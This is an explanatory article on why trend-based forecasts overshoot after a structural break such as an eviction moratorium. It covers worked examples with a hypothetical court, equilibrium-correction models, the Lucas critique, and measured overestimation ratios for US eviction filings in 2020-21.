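# Forecasting under structural breaks: why trend-based forecasts overshoot when a policy intervention changes the outcome

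## What is a structural break, and how can a policy cause one?

A structural break is a change in the process that generates a time series, after which a model fitted to the earlier data no longer describes what happens. A time series is a set of repeated measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a country's monthly unemployment rate or the number of eviction cases that landlords file each month in a county's courts. Wars, financial crises, new technologies and changes in the law can all cause structural breaks.

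In statistics, an intervention is a deliberate policy act that changes the outcome. One example is a moratorium, which temporarily bans a legal act such as filing an eviction case. During the COVID-19 pandemic, moratoria and related measures kept eviction filings in many American cities far below their usual level, so forecasts that simply extended the earlier figures would have been much too high.

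### How a trend-based forecast works

An analyst usually forecasts a series by fitting a model to it. The model is a formula with unknown numbers called parameters, and fitting means choosing the parameter values that best match a stretch of past data, called the estimation window. The forecast origin is the last date whose data the analyst could use, and the horizon is the number of periods from the origin to the date being forecast. A trend-based forecast carries the level, trend and seasonal pattern of the past data forward to that date.

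About the simplest version is the drift method, which the textbook chapter *Some simple forecasting methods* sets out. It takes the last observed value and adds the average past change once for every period ahead:

forecast for month T + h = y(T) + h × [y(T) − y(1)] / (T − 1)

Here T is the forecast origin, h is the horizon, and y(1) and y(T) are the first and last observations. The forecast is the value h periods past T on the straight line through those two points.

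In a hypothetical court, landlords file 705 cases in month 1, and filings rise by five each month to reach 1,000 in month 60. An analyst who extends that trend from month 60 forecasts 1,000 + 12 × 5 = 1,060 filings for month 72. Real filings vary seasonally and randomly, and forecasters use more elaborate models, but those models also project past patterns forward.

Such a forecast can work in a changing environment. *What can be forecast?*, from the same textbook, explains that forecasters rarely assume an unchanging environment and instead assume that it will keep changing in the same way. The drift method, for example, works well for a court whose caseload grows by five a month. Its forecasts go wrong when the growth stops, reverses, or continues from a quite different level.

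### Kinds of break

A location shift is a structural break in which the average level of the series moves to a new value. If filings at the invented court dropped from 1,000 to about 500 and then kept rising by five a month, the forecast would be too high by about 500 at every horizon. With a change in slope, the error starts small and grows. If filings instead continued from 1,000 but rose by only two a month, the forecast would be 36 too high for month 72 and 180 too high for month 120.

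Researchers who evaluate policies often write both kinds of change into a single regression. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard form:

Y = β0 + β1T + β2X + β3TX

Y is the outcome, T is time, and X is an indicator equal to 0 before the intervention and 1 after it. The coefficient β1 is the earlier trend, β2 is the change in level and β3 is the change in slope.

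Now let a moratorium begin in the invented court in month 61 and run through month 76, and let it halve the number of cases that landlords would otherwise have filed. In month 72 they would have filed 1,060, so they file 530. The level has obviously fallen. But the slope has changed too, because half of a series that grows by 5 a month grows by only 2.5. Fitted to these data, the regression gives β1 = 5, β3 = −2.5 and β2 = −350, which is a puzzling number, since filings in month 61 are 502.5 below the old line. The reason is that β2 in this form measures the gap back at month 0. *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* avoids the problem by counting time in the last term from the start of the intervention, and β2 then comes out at −502.5. (On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentages, the moratorium is a pure location shift with no change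 in slope at all. For a policy that removes a share of cases rather than a fixed number, that is often the more natural scale.)

A series can also break in its dynamics, meaning how strongly each value depends on the values before it. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, call this a stochastic break and note that it may or may not bias forecasts. If each month's value equals a constant, plus a fraction of last month's value, plus noise, the series' long-run average is the constant divided by one minus the fraction. When the constant is zero, the average is zero whatever the fraction, so a change in the fraction leaves forecasts right on average. When the constant is 500, raising the fraction from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the average from 1,000 to 1,250, so the change in dynamics also shifts the level. Clements and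 Hendry identify unanticipated location shifts as the main cause of systematic forecast failure.

An outlier differs from a structural break because the underlying process does not change. If a burst pipe closes the court for a month and filings then return to their old path, the analyst does best to ignore that month. Statisticians use the term "transitory change" for a case between an outlier and a lasting shift, in which the level jumps and the effect fades over several periods.

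These distinctions are harder to draw at the end of a series than on a finished chart. *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis*, from the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, is dated 26 March 2020, when the first affected figures were just coming in. It acknowledged that a major economic change at first looks like a single outlier. It recommended that statisticians treat the new data points at least as outliers, then relabel them as a transitory change or a level shift once more observations arrived. Similarly, an analyst at the invented court who sees filings fall from 1,000 to about 500 in month 61 can't yet tell which kind of change it is, because a single observation is consistent with all of them.

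Definitions also differ on whether a break has to last. Clements and Hendry's *Forecasting with Breaks* defines a structural break as a permanent change in a model's parameters, so a moratorium with an expiry date would not strictly qualify. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar's *Forecasting interrupted time series* (2024) uses the looser idea of an interruption and lists temporary policy changes among its causes. In the simplest case it describes, the level shifts once when the disruption starts and again when it ends. A moratorium fits this description well, as two location shifts of opposite sign separated by a period whose length the forecaster may not know. New York State, for example, froze eviction filings from 22 March to 7 July 2020 and again from 28 December. An analyst at month 66 of the invented series can forecast month 72 without knowing whether the ban is temporary, provided it is still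 in force then, but needs to know for month 80 because a temporary ban may have ended by that point.

Finally, a break is always relative to a model. Clements and Hendry illustrate this by adding to a model an indicator that switches on at the date of the change and lets every parameter take a new value. The enlarged model has constant parameters, so it has no break, although the data are the same. By that reasoning, an analyst who knew at month 60 that filings would halve from month 61 could build the halving into the model and forecast 530 for month 72 without error. In practice, the analyst may know the announced date of a moratorium but not how many filings it will prevent.

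### The moratorium and the shock that prompted it

Normally, a tenant loses income, misses rent and receives a notice, and the landlord then files an eviction case in court. A model fitted to past filings reflects how often each of these steps led to the next. A moratorium causes a structural break by blocking the last step. Tenants still fall behind on rent, but the filings that would normally follow do not appear. Adding unemployment to the model as a predictor would not help, and might make the forecast worse, because the moratorium has suspended the old relationship between unemployment and filings.

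The stage at which a moratorium halts the eviction process matters a good deal. *US Eviction Filing Patterns in 2020* (Hepburn, Louis, Fish and colleagues, 2021) recorded the earliest stage that each American jurisdiction froze. Minnesota stopped landlords from even giving notice, Connecticut stopped them from filing, and Arizona froze only the enforcement of evictions, so landlords there could still open cases. All of these were eviction moratoria, but only some legally blocked the filings that the researchers were counting.

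The pandemic was a separate shock that no policymaker chose, and on its own it would probably have increased eviction filings. Hepburn, Haas and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-era policies cut eviction filings by more than half*, point out that the layoffs of spring 2020 fell heavily on retail, services and tourism, which employ many renters. Governments brought in protections because they feared a wave of evictions, so the policies arrived within weeks of the shock. The shock and the policies pushed filings in opposite directions, and the court records show only the net result.

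Alongside the moratoria, the policy response included stimulus payments, larger unemployment benefits and some rental assistance, all of which helped tenants pay their rent, so that landlords had less reason to file. Some courts also closed altogether. *US Eviction Filing Patterns in 2020* treats the fall in filings as the joint effect of all these measures and reports that the importance of each could not be assessed separately.

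Eviction filings jumped in the gap between two federal moratoriums in 2020. The first, under the CARES Act relief law, covered roughly a third of renter households, and landlords at those properties could start filing again in the week of 23 August. The second, an order from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), took effect on 4 September. By the week of 30 August, filings were back at their pre-pandemic level, and in places with no state or local ban they were 12 percent above the historical average. Filings there had not exceeded 68 percent of that average in any other week since the pandemic began. The pandemic continued throughout the gap, so the lapse in protection is by far the most likely cause of the jump. However, the 12 percent figure is a poor guide to how the pandemic alone would have affected filings, because it includes cases that landlords had been holding back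 for months.

Comparisons between cities also suggest that policy reduced eviction filings. Princeton University's Eviction Lab (2021), which tracks filings, found that while the CDC order was in force, they ran at 91 percent of the historical average in Las Vegas but below 12 percent in Austin and in Minneapolis–St. Paul, where state or local governments had adopted stronger protections. The pandemic reached all of these cities, but their economies and courts also differ, so policy does not explain all of this wide gap.

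### Forecast, counterfactual, baseline and outcome

Four quantities are easy to confuse once an intervention is in place. The observed outcome is what happened, which was 530 filings in month 72 of the invented series. The forecast is what the analyst computed for that month at the origin, which was 1,060. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the intervention and with everything else the same, including any shock, and nobody ever observes it. The baseline is the number an analyst uses in place of the counterfactual, such as an average of earlier years.

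In the invented series, the forecast and the counterfactual are the same because only the moratorium disturbed the trend. Some textbook definitions assume this. Lopez Bernal and colleagues, for example, describe the counterfactual as the scenario in which the intervention did not take place and the existing trend continued unchanged. But in 2020 the trend would not necessarily have continued without the moratorium. The same tutorial warns about events that occur around the same time as an intervention and also affect the outcome, and a pandemic that puts millions of renters out of work is a clear example.

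*US Eviction Filing Patterns in 2020* calculates its baseline for nearly every site by averaging filings from several earlier years, in some cases going back to 2012. That gave 594,731 expected cases between 15 March and 31 December, against 208,563 observed. The average describes a typical year, with neither a pandemic nor a moratorium. Judging the policy requires an estimate of filings in 2020 with the pandemic but without moratoria, which is harder to produce.

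The overestimation ratio is the forecast or baseline divided by the observed outcome. For month 72 it is 1,060 / 530 = 2, and for the American sites it is about 2.85. Percentages can mislead because they depend on which number is the base. With a ratio of 2, the forecast was 100 percent above the outcome, but the outcome was 50 percent below the forecast. The ratio stays at 2 throughout the invented moratorium, while the gap in cases widens from 502.5 in month 61 to 540 in month 76.

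When the forecast equals the counterfactual, the ratio depends on one number only. If the intervention suppresses a share s of the cases that would have occurred, the observed outcome is (1 − s) times the counterfactual, and so

overestimation ratio = 1 / (1 − s)

| Share suppressed (s) | Overestimation ratio |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 10 |

The ratio rises faster as suppression increases. It doubles as suppression goes from zero to 50 percent, and is multiplied by two and a half as suppression goes from 75 to 90 percent. A strict moratorium can therefore leave a competently built forecast far too high.

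If a shock has moved the counterfactual away from the forecast, the ratio of forecast to actual filings becomes (forecast / counterfactual) × 1 / (1 − s). Suppose a recession would have raised filings in month 72 by 20 percent, to 1,272, and the moratorium still halves them, to 636. The forecast made at month 60 is still 1,060, so the ratio falls to 1.67. An analyst who treated the forecast as the counterfactual would conclude that the moratorium had suppressed 40 percent of filings and prevented 424, when it had suppressed half and prevented 636.

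## Why does a model fitted before the intervention keep overshooting?

A model fitted before an intervention keeps overshooting because it still uses the average level of the series from before the intervention. In many common models, each month's new data shift the forecast only briefly before it returns to that old level. Clements and Hendry (2008) explain this in plain language in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*. They use the term "forecast failure" for forecasts that are significantly less accurate than the model's fit to past data would suggest. A volatile series may therefore be hard to forecast without any forecast failure.

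### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Take a second invented court, with no trend or seasonal pattern, where monthly filings follow this equation:

filings = 1,000 + 40 × (U − 5) + 3 × (R − 100) + noise

U is the local unemployment rate, which averages 5 percent, and R is a rent index, which averages 100. The noise averages zero, so filings average 1,000.

Suppose the analyst doesn't know that rents matter and fits a model with unemployment alone. The forecasts will be too low when rents are high and too high when rents are low. Since R − 100 averages zero, these errors cancel out over time. Leaving out rents therefore adds variance, which is the scatter of errors around their average, but no bias, which is an average error above or below zero.

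Clements and Hendry conclude that neither a wrongly specified model nor imprecisely estimated coefficients cause forecast failure by themselves. If conditions stay the same, a wrongly specified model forecasts new data about as well, on average, as it fitted the old data, because any missing variable was already making the past fit worse. The exception is a model that gets the level or trend wrong. For example, a model without a trend, applied to a series that has one, soon produces large errors in one direction.

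If a moratorium lowers the average from 1,000 to 500, even an analyst who has the exact pre-moratorium equation, rents included, will produce forecasts that still average 1,000. The forecasts will be 500 too high on average every month until the analyst changes the 1,000 or the moratorium ends.

Changes in the other coefficients do much less damage. If the effect of unemployment doubles from 40 to 80 cases per percentage point, the old model forecasts 40 too few filings when unemployment is 6 percent and 40 too many when it is 4 percent. The errors grow, but they still cancel out as long as unemployment keeps averaging 5 percent. (In a deep recession it would not. With unemployment stuck at 10 percent, the same change in the coefficient would leave forecasts 200 too low.)

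Clements and Hendry simulated two variables, each of which depends on the previous values of both. In one run they changed every intercept and feedback coefficient by 30 to 100 standard deviations of the model's random error, but kept the long-run averages the same. The resulting graph looks almost identical to the graph of a run with no changes. In another run they changed only the long-run averages, by three standard deviations, and the break is obvious in the graph.

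In their 2010 paper, Clements and Hendry sort forecast errors into seven sources. The table applies their scheme to the invented court.

| Source of error | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in level or trend after the forecast origin | A moratorium halves filings | Bias |
| Change in other coefficients | Unemployment starts to matter more | Variance, unless the average moves too |
| Wrong level or trend in the fitted model | The analyst overlooks an earlier break | Bias |
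| Wrong variables or lags | The analyst leaves out rents | Variance, if the omitted terms average zero |
| Errors in the latest data | Clerks have not yet entered all of last month's cases | Like a temporary location shift, until revision |
| Imprecise estimates | Sixty months of data leave the coefficients uncertain | Mostly variance |
| Unpredictable noise | Filings vary by chance | Variance |

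More data or better-chosen variables can reduce several of these errors. But if a model fitted well for years and then overshoots month after month, the most likely cause is a location shift, and estimating the old coefficients with a more sophisticated method will not help.

### Why forecasts return to the old level

The equation above has no memory, but most forecasting models use recent values of the series. One might expect this to solve the problem, since a model that takes in the latest filings takes in the effect of the moratorium too. It helps only in part, as a first-order autoregression shows. In this model, each month's value depends on the value of the month before:

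filings next month = 1,000 + 0.8 × (filings this month − 1,000) + noise

The 1,000 is the equilibrium mean, the level to which the model's forecasts return after a disturbance. If filings reach 1,100 this month, the forecast is 1,080 for next month, 1,064 for the month after, and so on back towards 1,000. That is sensible while the average really is 1,000. The general formula, which Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, also use, is:

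forecast for h months ahead = μ + ρ^h × (latest value − μ)

Here μ is the equilibrium mean and ρ is the coefficient, 0.8 in this case.

Now the true mean falls to 500 and the coefficient stays at 0.8. Without noise, filings fall from 1,000 to 900, then 820, then 756, and eventually settle at 500. An analyst who still uses the old equation forecasts 1,000, 920 and 856 for the first three months. Each forecast is 100 too high because the equation uses the latest filings but still includes the old mean of 1,000. Clements and Hendry prove in the 2010 paper that, in a much wider class of models, the bias of the one-step forecast also repeats unchanged each period after the shift.

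They compare this with a crude rule, which forecasts that the next change will equal the last one. In the invented court, the rule also misses the first month by 100. It then forecasts 800 when filings are 820, and 740 when they are 756, so its error falls from 20 to 16 and keeps shrinking by a fifth each month. The rule is a worse description of the court both before and after the break, but its forecasts don't return to an old average.

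A moratorium could also push filings down to 500 at once. Once they have settled there, the speed of the fall makes no difference, and the old model gives the following forecasts:

| Months ahead | Forecast | Expected filings | Overestimation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 500 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 744 | 500 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 869 | 500 | 1.74 |
| 12 | 966 | 500 | 1.93 |
| 24 | 998 | 500 | 2.00 |

The forecasts stay the same however long filings remain at 500. After a year of low figures, the analyst still forecasts 966 for twelve months ahead. The error is (1 − ρ^h) times the fall in the mean, so it grows with the horizon and approaches 500. An analyst who checks only next month's forecast would find it 20 percent too high and might accept that, even though a budget for the following year would assume nearly twice as many cases as will arrive.

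The forecasts depend heavily on the coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.5, the one-month forecast is 750 and the twelve-month forecast is almost 1,000. With 0.95, they are 525 and 730. With a coefficient of exactly 1, there is no pull, and the forecast at every horizon is the latest value.

Economists used to call many models of this kind "error-correction models". Clements and Hendry prefer "equilibrium-correction" because, after a location shift, the models correct towards an equilibrium that no longer exists, so they do not correct their errors. The class includes ordinary regressions, autoregressions with several variables, the large theory-based models that many economists use to study whole economies, and common models of financial volatility.

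Their real example is also a break caused by a change in the law. In 1984 the United Kingdom introduced interest-bearing retail sight deposits, accounts that customers can draw on without notice. This made it cheaper to hold money in such accounts, and people held more of it. Clements and Hendry used quarterly data from 1964 to mid-1985 to estimate a model of M1, a narrow measure of the money supply that includes these deposits. The model fitted well, and its money equation had been stable for almost a decade. For the next four years, it forecast falls in inflation-adjusted M1 one quarter ahead, while M1 was rising faster than ever before. Here the forecasts were too low, because the policy raised the outcome.

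Rewriting the same estimated model in terms of changes from one quarter to the next removed most of the bias. The original model was biased because it left out the interest rate on the deposits themselves, which had been zero until the law changed. Unlike in the invented court, most of the multi-quarter forecasts were more accurate than the one-quarter forecasts, because the model was forecasting the growth of money, and the long-run growth rate had not shifted. How the bias changes with the horizon therefore depends on whether the analyst is forecasting a level or a rate of growth.

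### How long different methods stay wrong

Five common forecasting methods recover from a break at very different speeds. Suppose monthly filings at the invented court stand at 1,000 through month 60, drop to 500 in month 61 and stay there. The table shows the error in each method's forecast for the next month, ignoring noise, after a given number of months under the moratorium.

| Method | 0 months | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
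|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend line | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Autoregression (0.8) | 500 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Exponential smoothing | 500 | 350 | 172 | 59 | 7 |
| Seasonal naive | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Random walk | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed trend line, which is flat here because the earlier data had no trend, keeps overshooting. The autoregression improves only once, and its twelve-month forecast remains 466 too high.

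Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation. The table uses a weight of 30 percent, so each monthly update removes 30 percent of the remaining error. With a weight of 10 percent, the forecast would recover more slowly and would still be 141 too high after twelve months.

A seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same month of the previous year. It is wrong by the full 500 for a year, then right once last year's figures also come from the moratorium. The random walk forecast repeats the latest value, so it is wrong only in the first month.

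None of the five methods predicts the drop. They differ only in how their forecasts behave afterwards, and those that adapt faster are noisier. If the noise in one month is unrelated to the noise in the next, a random walk forecast has twice the error variance of a forecast that uses the correct average, because it carries last month's noise into the next month. Robust forecasts accept some of this extra noise in order to adapt quickly.

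Refitting the model every month only partly corrects the overshoot if the estimation window keeps all the old data. After twelve months of moratorium, the average of all 72 observations is 917, which is still 417 too high. A straight line refitted to the same data gives 705 for month 73. Because the line fits the single drop as a continuing decline of almost six cases a month, it would fall below 500 about three years later.

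An autoregression can do better. Castle and colleagues explain that when the model ignores a shift in the mean of the data, estimation pushes its coefficient towards 1, and it starts to behave like a random walk. They fitted a first-order autoregression to monthly UK output for 2019 and 2020, including the collapse during the first lockdown. It fitted those two years very poorly but forecast January 2021 to June 2022 well. Both results arose because the model was no longer pulled strongly towards a fixed average.

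In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) tested three forecasting methods on simulated data. They generated 300 monthly series of 144 observations each from a standard seasonal model, then made a copy of each series with one added level shift, three times the median standard deviation of the series. The two versions were identical before the shift. Each method forecast the last 18 months of both versions, so any difference in accuracy came from the shift alone. They repeated the exercise five times for each of six shift positions.

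The test compared a seasonal naive forecast, AutoETS (which chooses a form of exponential smoothing automatically) and NHITS, a neural network that was given only the last 18 observations as input. Accuracy was scored by the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a method's average error by the average error of a seasonal naive forecast on the training data. Lower scores are better. Without a break, NHITS scored 0.716, AutoETS 0.807 and the seasonal naive forecast 1.012. The next table shows how much the break added to these scores.

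| Position of the break | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the origin | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| 36 months before | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| 18 months before | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.334 |
| 6 months before | 1.140 | 0.150 | 1.393 |
| 1 month before | 1.620 | 1.441 | 1.903 |
| 6 months after | 1.140 | 1.280 | 1.333 |

The number of forecasts at the old level explains the seasonal naive column. If the break came six months before the origin, half of the last twelve months are at the old level, and repeating those twelve months over an 18-month horizon puts 12 of the 18 forecasts at that level. If the break came one month before the origin, 17 of the 18 are at the old level. The ratio of the two errors in the table, 1.140 to 1.620, is almost the same as 12 to 17.

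AutoETS fits the whole history, so it pays a small price even for breaks in the distant past, but it had absorbed most of a break after six months. At that point its total error was 0.96, against 2.11 for NHITS, which had been the most accurate method when there was no break. The neural network was almost immune to breaks three or more years back and suffered badly from those inside its 18-month input. (The figure for a break exactly 18 months back is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.229.)

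No method handled a break one month before the forecast origin, when the single observation at the new level could still have been an outlier.

The researchers work at Nixtla, which develops the SynForecast library, but this test compares forecasting methods, not the library with its rivals. The more important limit is that the series are artificial, with one clean and permanent shift. The results are good evidence that recovery depends on how a method uses its history, but a court can't use them to predict the size of its own forecast errors.

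### Why the prediction intervals fail too

Forecasters usually publish a range around the central forecast, such as a 95 percent prediction interval, which should contain 95 percent of outcomes. Clements and Hendry point out that the standard calculation accounts only for future random shocks of the usual size and imprecision in the estimated coefficients. Both are estimated from past data, and the calculation does not allow for a change in the average itself.

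Suppose the noise in the invented autoregression has a standard deviation of 30 cases. With filings settled at 500, the one-month forecast is 600, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 541 to 659. Only about 8 percent of outcomes will fall inside that interval. The twelve-month interval runs from about 868 to 1,063. An outcome of 500 is more than nine forecast standard deviations below its centre, so the old model assigns almost no probability to an ordinary month under the moratorium. After 1984, almost all outcomes for UK money likewise fell outside the one-quarter-ahead 95 percent intervals.

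Using a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme shocks are more common than the usual bell curve implies, would not correct the overshoot. Under such a model, a very low month is a chance event, and the next surprise could just as easily be a high one. After a location shift, however, the outcomes keep falling on the same side of the forecast. Fat tails widen the forecast interval but do not move its centre. To include 500, a symmetric interval around 966 would have to stretch from 500 to about 1,430, which would be of little use to anyone planning a court's workload.

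The analyst also could not have found the problem by testing the model more thoroughly before the moratorium. A good record up to month 60 shows only that the model suited the conditions until then. Clements and Hendry note that no test on earlier data can reveal in advance a failure caused by a shift during the forecast period.

### The Lucas critique

The statistical argument so far applies to any location shift, whether a policy or an earthquake causes it. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave a separate reason to distrust old relationships when the cause is a policy: people change their behaviour when the rules change.

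Economists at the time commonly estimated a model's coefficients from past data, then fed in different policies and compared the results. This method assumes that the coefficients stay the same under every policy. Lucas objected that the coefficients summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect to happen, including what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore the coefficients, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models", as Lucas put it.

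One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier researchers had estimated its effect by assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But if firms believe a credit will soon expire, they have a strong reason to bring purchases forward. Assuming a 14 percent cost of capital and 15 percent annual depreciation, Lucas calculated that the introduction of a frequent but short-lived credit would increase a firm's desired investment by about seven times as much as a permanent one. Under a more realistic pattern, in which the credit is absent for five years on average and then available for one, the effect was about 4.5 times as large. Lucas expected slower adjustment by firms to reduce that number somewhat, but a model estimated for permanent credits would still be badly wrong about temporary ones.

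A ban on eviction filings breaks a forecasting model even if nobody's expectations change, so Lucas's argument matters more for the decisions that the ban leaves open. A landlord who expects the ban to end in a month may wait to file, while one who expects it to last a year has more reason to agree to a payment plan or sell the property. Two bans with identical wording could therefore have different effects if people expect one to last longer, and an estimate from a short ban may not apply to a long one.

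Lucas thought his argument had "only occasional" significance for short-term forecasting, because practical forecasters keep adjusting their models in light of recent errors and most behaviour changes slowly. The exceptions he mentioned included an explicitly temporary income tax surcharge, which would immediately change the relationship between income and spending. He mainly objected to using these models to compare policies, and he argued that a good forecasting record is no evidence that a model can do that.

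The main reply to this critique is that whether a given relationship changes with policy is a factual question that researchers can test. They test for super exogeneity, which roughly means that the relationship's coefficients stay the same when the process behind its explanatory variables changes. For example, to find out whether the link between interest rates and the demand for money stays the same when central bank policy changes, a researcher first looks for a time when the behaviour of interest rates clearly changed, and then checks whether the coefficients of the money equation changed with it. If they did not, the critique does not apply to that equation for that change. Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon (1998), in *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, discuss super exogeneity as part of the conditions for reliable policy analysis.

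Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined the evidence in every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper, and found virtually no empirical support for the critique. Tests of super exogeneity refuted it for UK money demand and many other economic relationships.

This is a strong argument against treating the critique as a universal law, but it does not show that old coefficients are safe to use in general. A relationship that held through moderate changes in interest rates may not hold under an untried policy. The tests can also miss changes that matter for policy, because shifts in coefficients are hard to detect when they leave the average unchanged, as Clements and Hendry note.

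The British money example supports both sides of the argument. The model failed after the 1984 law, but Clements and Hendry trace the failure to a missing interest rate and say that a breakdown depends on whether the forecaster updates that variable for the new law. People may have responded to interest rates much as before, while the rate that mattered to them had changed. Similarly, the link between losing a job and missing the rent might survive a ban on eviction filings, although the income support of 2020 put even that link in doubt.

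## How large have the overshoots been?

In the best-documented cases from 2020 and 2021, the overestimation ratio ranged from about 1.1 to about 12. Most of that spread reflects how strictly and for how long governments restrained the outcome, but some of it depends on which figure is used as the numerator. The eviction ratios below use historical averages, which are what a forecaster would have predicted by assuming an ordinary year. The insolvency ratios use forecasts that two credit insurers published before the outcome was known. For Germany, there is also a ratio based on a fitted model, run afterwards, which estimates the outcome if the old relationship with the economy had held.

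### Eviction filings

The longest record covers 31 American cities, where Hepburn and colleagues counted almost 600,000 eviction filings between 15 March 2020 and the end of 2021. At the average rate of earlier years, there would have been over 1.4 million. Filings were 57.6 percent below that average, so a forecast based on it would have been about 2.4 times the actual number.

The historical average would have been a reasonable forecast at the start of March 2020, although nobody published it as one. Fish, Lemmerman and colleagues (2020), in *Eviction Moratoria have Prevented Over a Million Eviction Filings in the U.S*, report that filings in early 2020 ran almost exactly at that average until the pandemic began. Whether the average also approximates what would have happened without the bans is a separate question. Its quality also varies by city. Hepburn, Haas and colleagues (2023), in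 *Protecting the Most Vulnerable*, the journal article behind the 31-city figures, use 2014 to 2019 for Austin but only 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2016 for Boston, so any drift in Boston's filings after 2016 distorts its ratio.

The ratio fell steeply during the period. In April 2020 filings dropped to 8.6 percent of the average, a ratio of about 12. By the autumn they had climbed to around 50 percent, a ratio of 2. The CDC order was in force by then, but about half the cities no longer had meaningful protections of their own. Filings stayed near that level until the Supreme Court struck down the order in late August 2021, and then rose slightly.

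The ratio rises steeply at high levels of suppression, so its fall from 12 to 2 overstates the change in the share of missing cases, which fell only from 91 to 50 percent. Averaging the monthly ratios is misleading for the same reason. For two months with the same normal caseload, with actual cases at 8.6 percent of normal in one and 50 percent in the other, the combined ratio is 3.4, but the mean of the two ratios is 6.8.

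The strength and length of local bans explain much of the difference between places. The next table combines Fish and colleagues' figures for 15 March to 30 November 2020 with the terms of each ban from *US Eviction Filing Patterns in 2020*.

| Place | State or local ban | Filings, share of average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | No notices or filings, 20 April to 17 October | Under 10% | Over 10 |
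| Minnesota | No notices or filings from 16 March, still in force | 10% | 10 |
| Houston | No hearings, 19 March to 19 May; filings allowed | Nearly 50% | Just over 2 |
| Wisconsin | No notices or filings, 27 March to 26 May | Almost 60% | About 1.7 |

Minnesota and neighbouring Wisconsin both banned landlords from filing for eviction, and the bans differed mainly in how long they lasted. Wisconsin's covered about two of the eight and a half months, which is too short to explain the state's whole drop in filings. Even if the ban had prevented every filing while it lasted, and filings had then returned immediately to normal, Wisconsin would have recorded about 77 percent of its usual total, but it recorded almost 60 percent. Something else kept filings down after May, presumably a mixture of the federal bans and income support.

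*US Eviction Filing Patterns in 2020* also shows that the ratio was higher where a ban stopped the eviction process at an earlier stage. It compares cities only for the weeks when their own bans were in force. Where the ban stopped notices or filings, new cases were at most 12.6 percent of the average, a ratio of about 8 or more. Cleveland's court accepted only emergency cases from 16 March to 15 June and received 148 filings, compared with the usual 1,192. In eight cities that allowed filings but suspended hearings, filings averaged 22.6 percent of the average, a ratio of 4.4. In Phoenix, which suspended only the enforcement of eviction orders, they reached 47.8 percent, a ratio of 2.1. The groups are small, and the federal CARES Act restrictions also applied in all of these cities, so the ordering is more informative than the exact levels.

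The same national rule produced very different ratios because local courts interpreted it differently. In cities where the CDC order was the only ban, filings from 4 September to the end of 2020 stayed below 40 percent of the average in Philadelphia, Richmond and New York (ratios above 2.5) but exceeded 80 percent in Columbus, Ohio, and three Florida cities (ratios below 1.25). The order also seems to have become less effective over time. Across these cities, filings averaged 48.7 percent of normal in September and 65.7 percent in December, so the ratio fell from about 2.1 to 1.5 even though the national rule did not change.

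Across the 31 cities, the ratio of expected to actual filings over the full period ranged from 1.3 in Las Vegas to 6.6 in Austin. It also varied within cities. Filings fell by almost two-thirds in neighbourhoods that normally have many evictions (a ratio of nearly 3), but by only a third in those that normally have few (a ratio of 1.5). In Pittsburgh's Hill District, a low-income area, landlords filed 186 cases in a period that would usually have had nearly 1,000. A legal aid office would still have expected far too many cases there if it had scaled a citywide forecast down to the neighbourhood and corrected it by the citywide ratio.

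A separate analysis supports the link between the type of ban and the size of the overshoot. The Cleveland Fed's *Making Sense of Eviction Trends during the Pandemic*, by the economist Hal Martin, combines data from 62 cities and counties that the bank tracked with data from 15 in the Eviction Lab's records. For the bank's sites, the baseline is the same month of 2019 rather than an average of several years. Martin estimated how filings changed while a local restriction was in force, controlling for lasting differences between places and for anything that affected every place in the same month. A local ban on filing was associated with 62 percent fewer filings, equivalent to a ratio of 2.6. Restrictions on later proceedings were associated with about 30 percent fewer filings, a ratio of 1.4, but that estimate is statistically uncertain.

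The lower numbers are consistent with the double-digit ratios in Boston and Minnesota because Martin's method removes everything common to all places, including the CDC order and national income support, and measures only what a local ban added. Martin also gives a reason why a ban on hearings might have an unclear effect. Some landlords may hurry to file to get an early place in the queue, while others may wait in the hope of settling with the tenant.

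Estimates for the whole country are less certain, because most American renters live in places where nobody was counting filings in real time. *US Eviction Filing Patterns in 2020* estimates filings in those places with a regression fitted to the tracked counties, which predicts each week's filings from a county's past filings, its population and the policies in force. For the untracked counties with usable historical data, it estimates 927,000 filings between 15 March and 31 December 2020, compared with more than 2.1 million in a typical year. The typical figure is about 2.3 times the 2020 estimate, close to the ratio for the 31 cities. Because the 2020 figure is estimated, with a 95 percent interval of 703,000 to 1,170,000 filings, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.

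### The warning that 30 to 40 million people were at risk

The most famous eviction estimate of 2020 was far higher than any of these baselines and came from a completely different method. On 7 August, Benfer, Robinson and colleagues (2020) warned in *The COVID-19 Eviction Crisis* that 30 to 40 million people in America, in 29 to 43 percent of renter households, could be at risk of eviction within months without "robust and swift intervention". In an ordinary year, landlords file about 3.7 million eviction cases in a country with some 43 million renter households.

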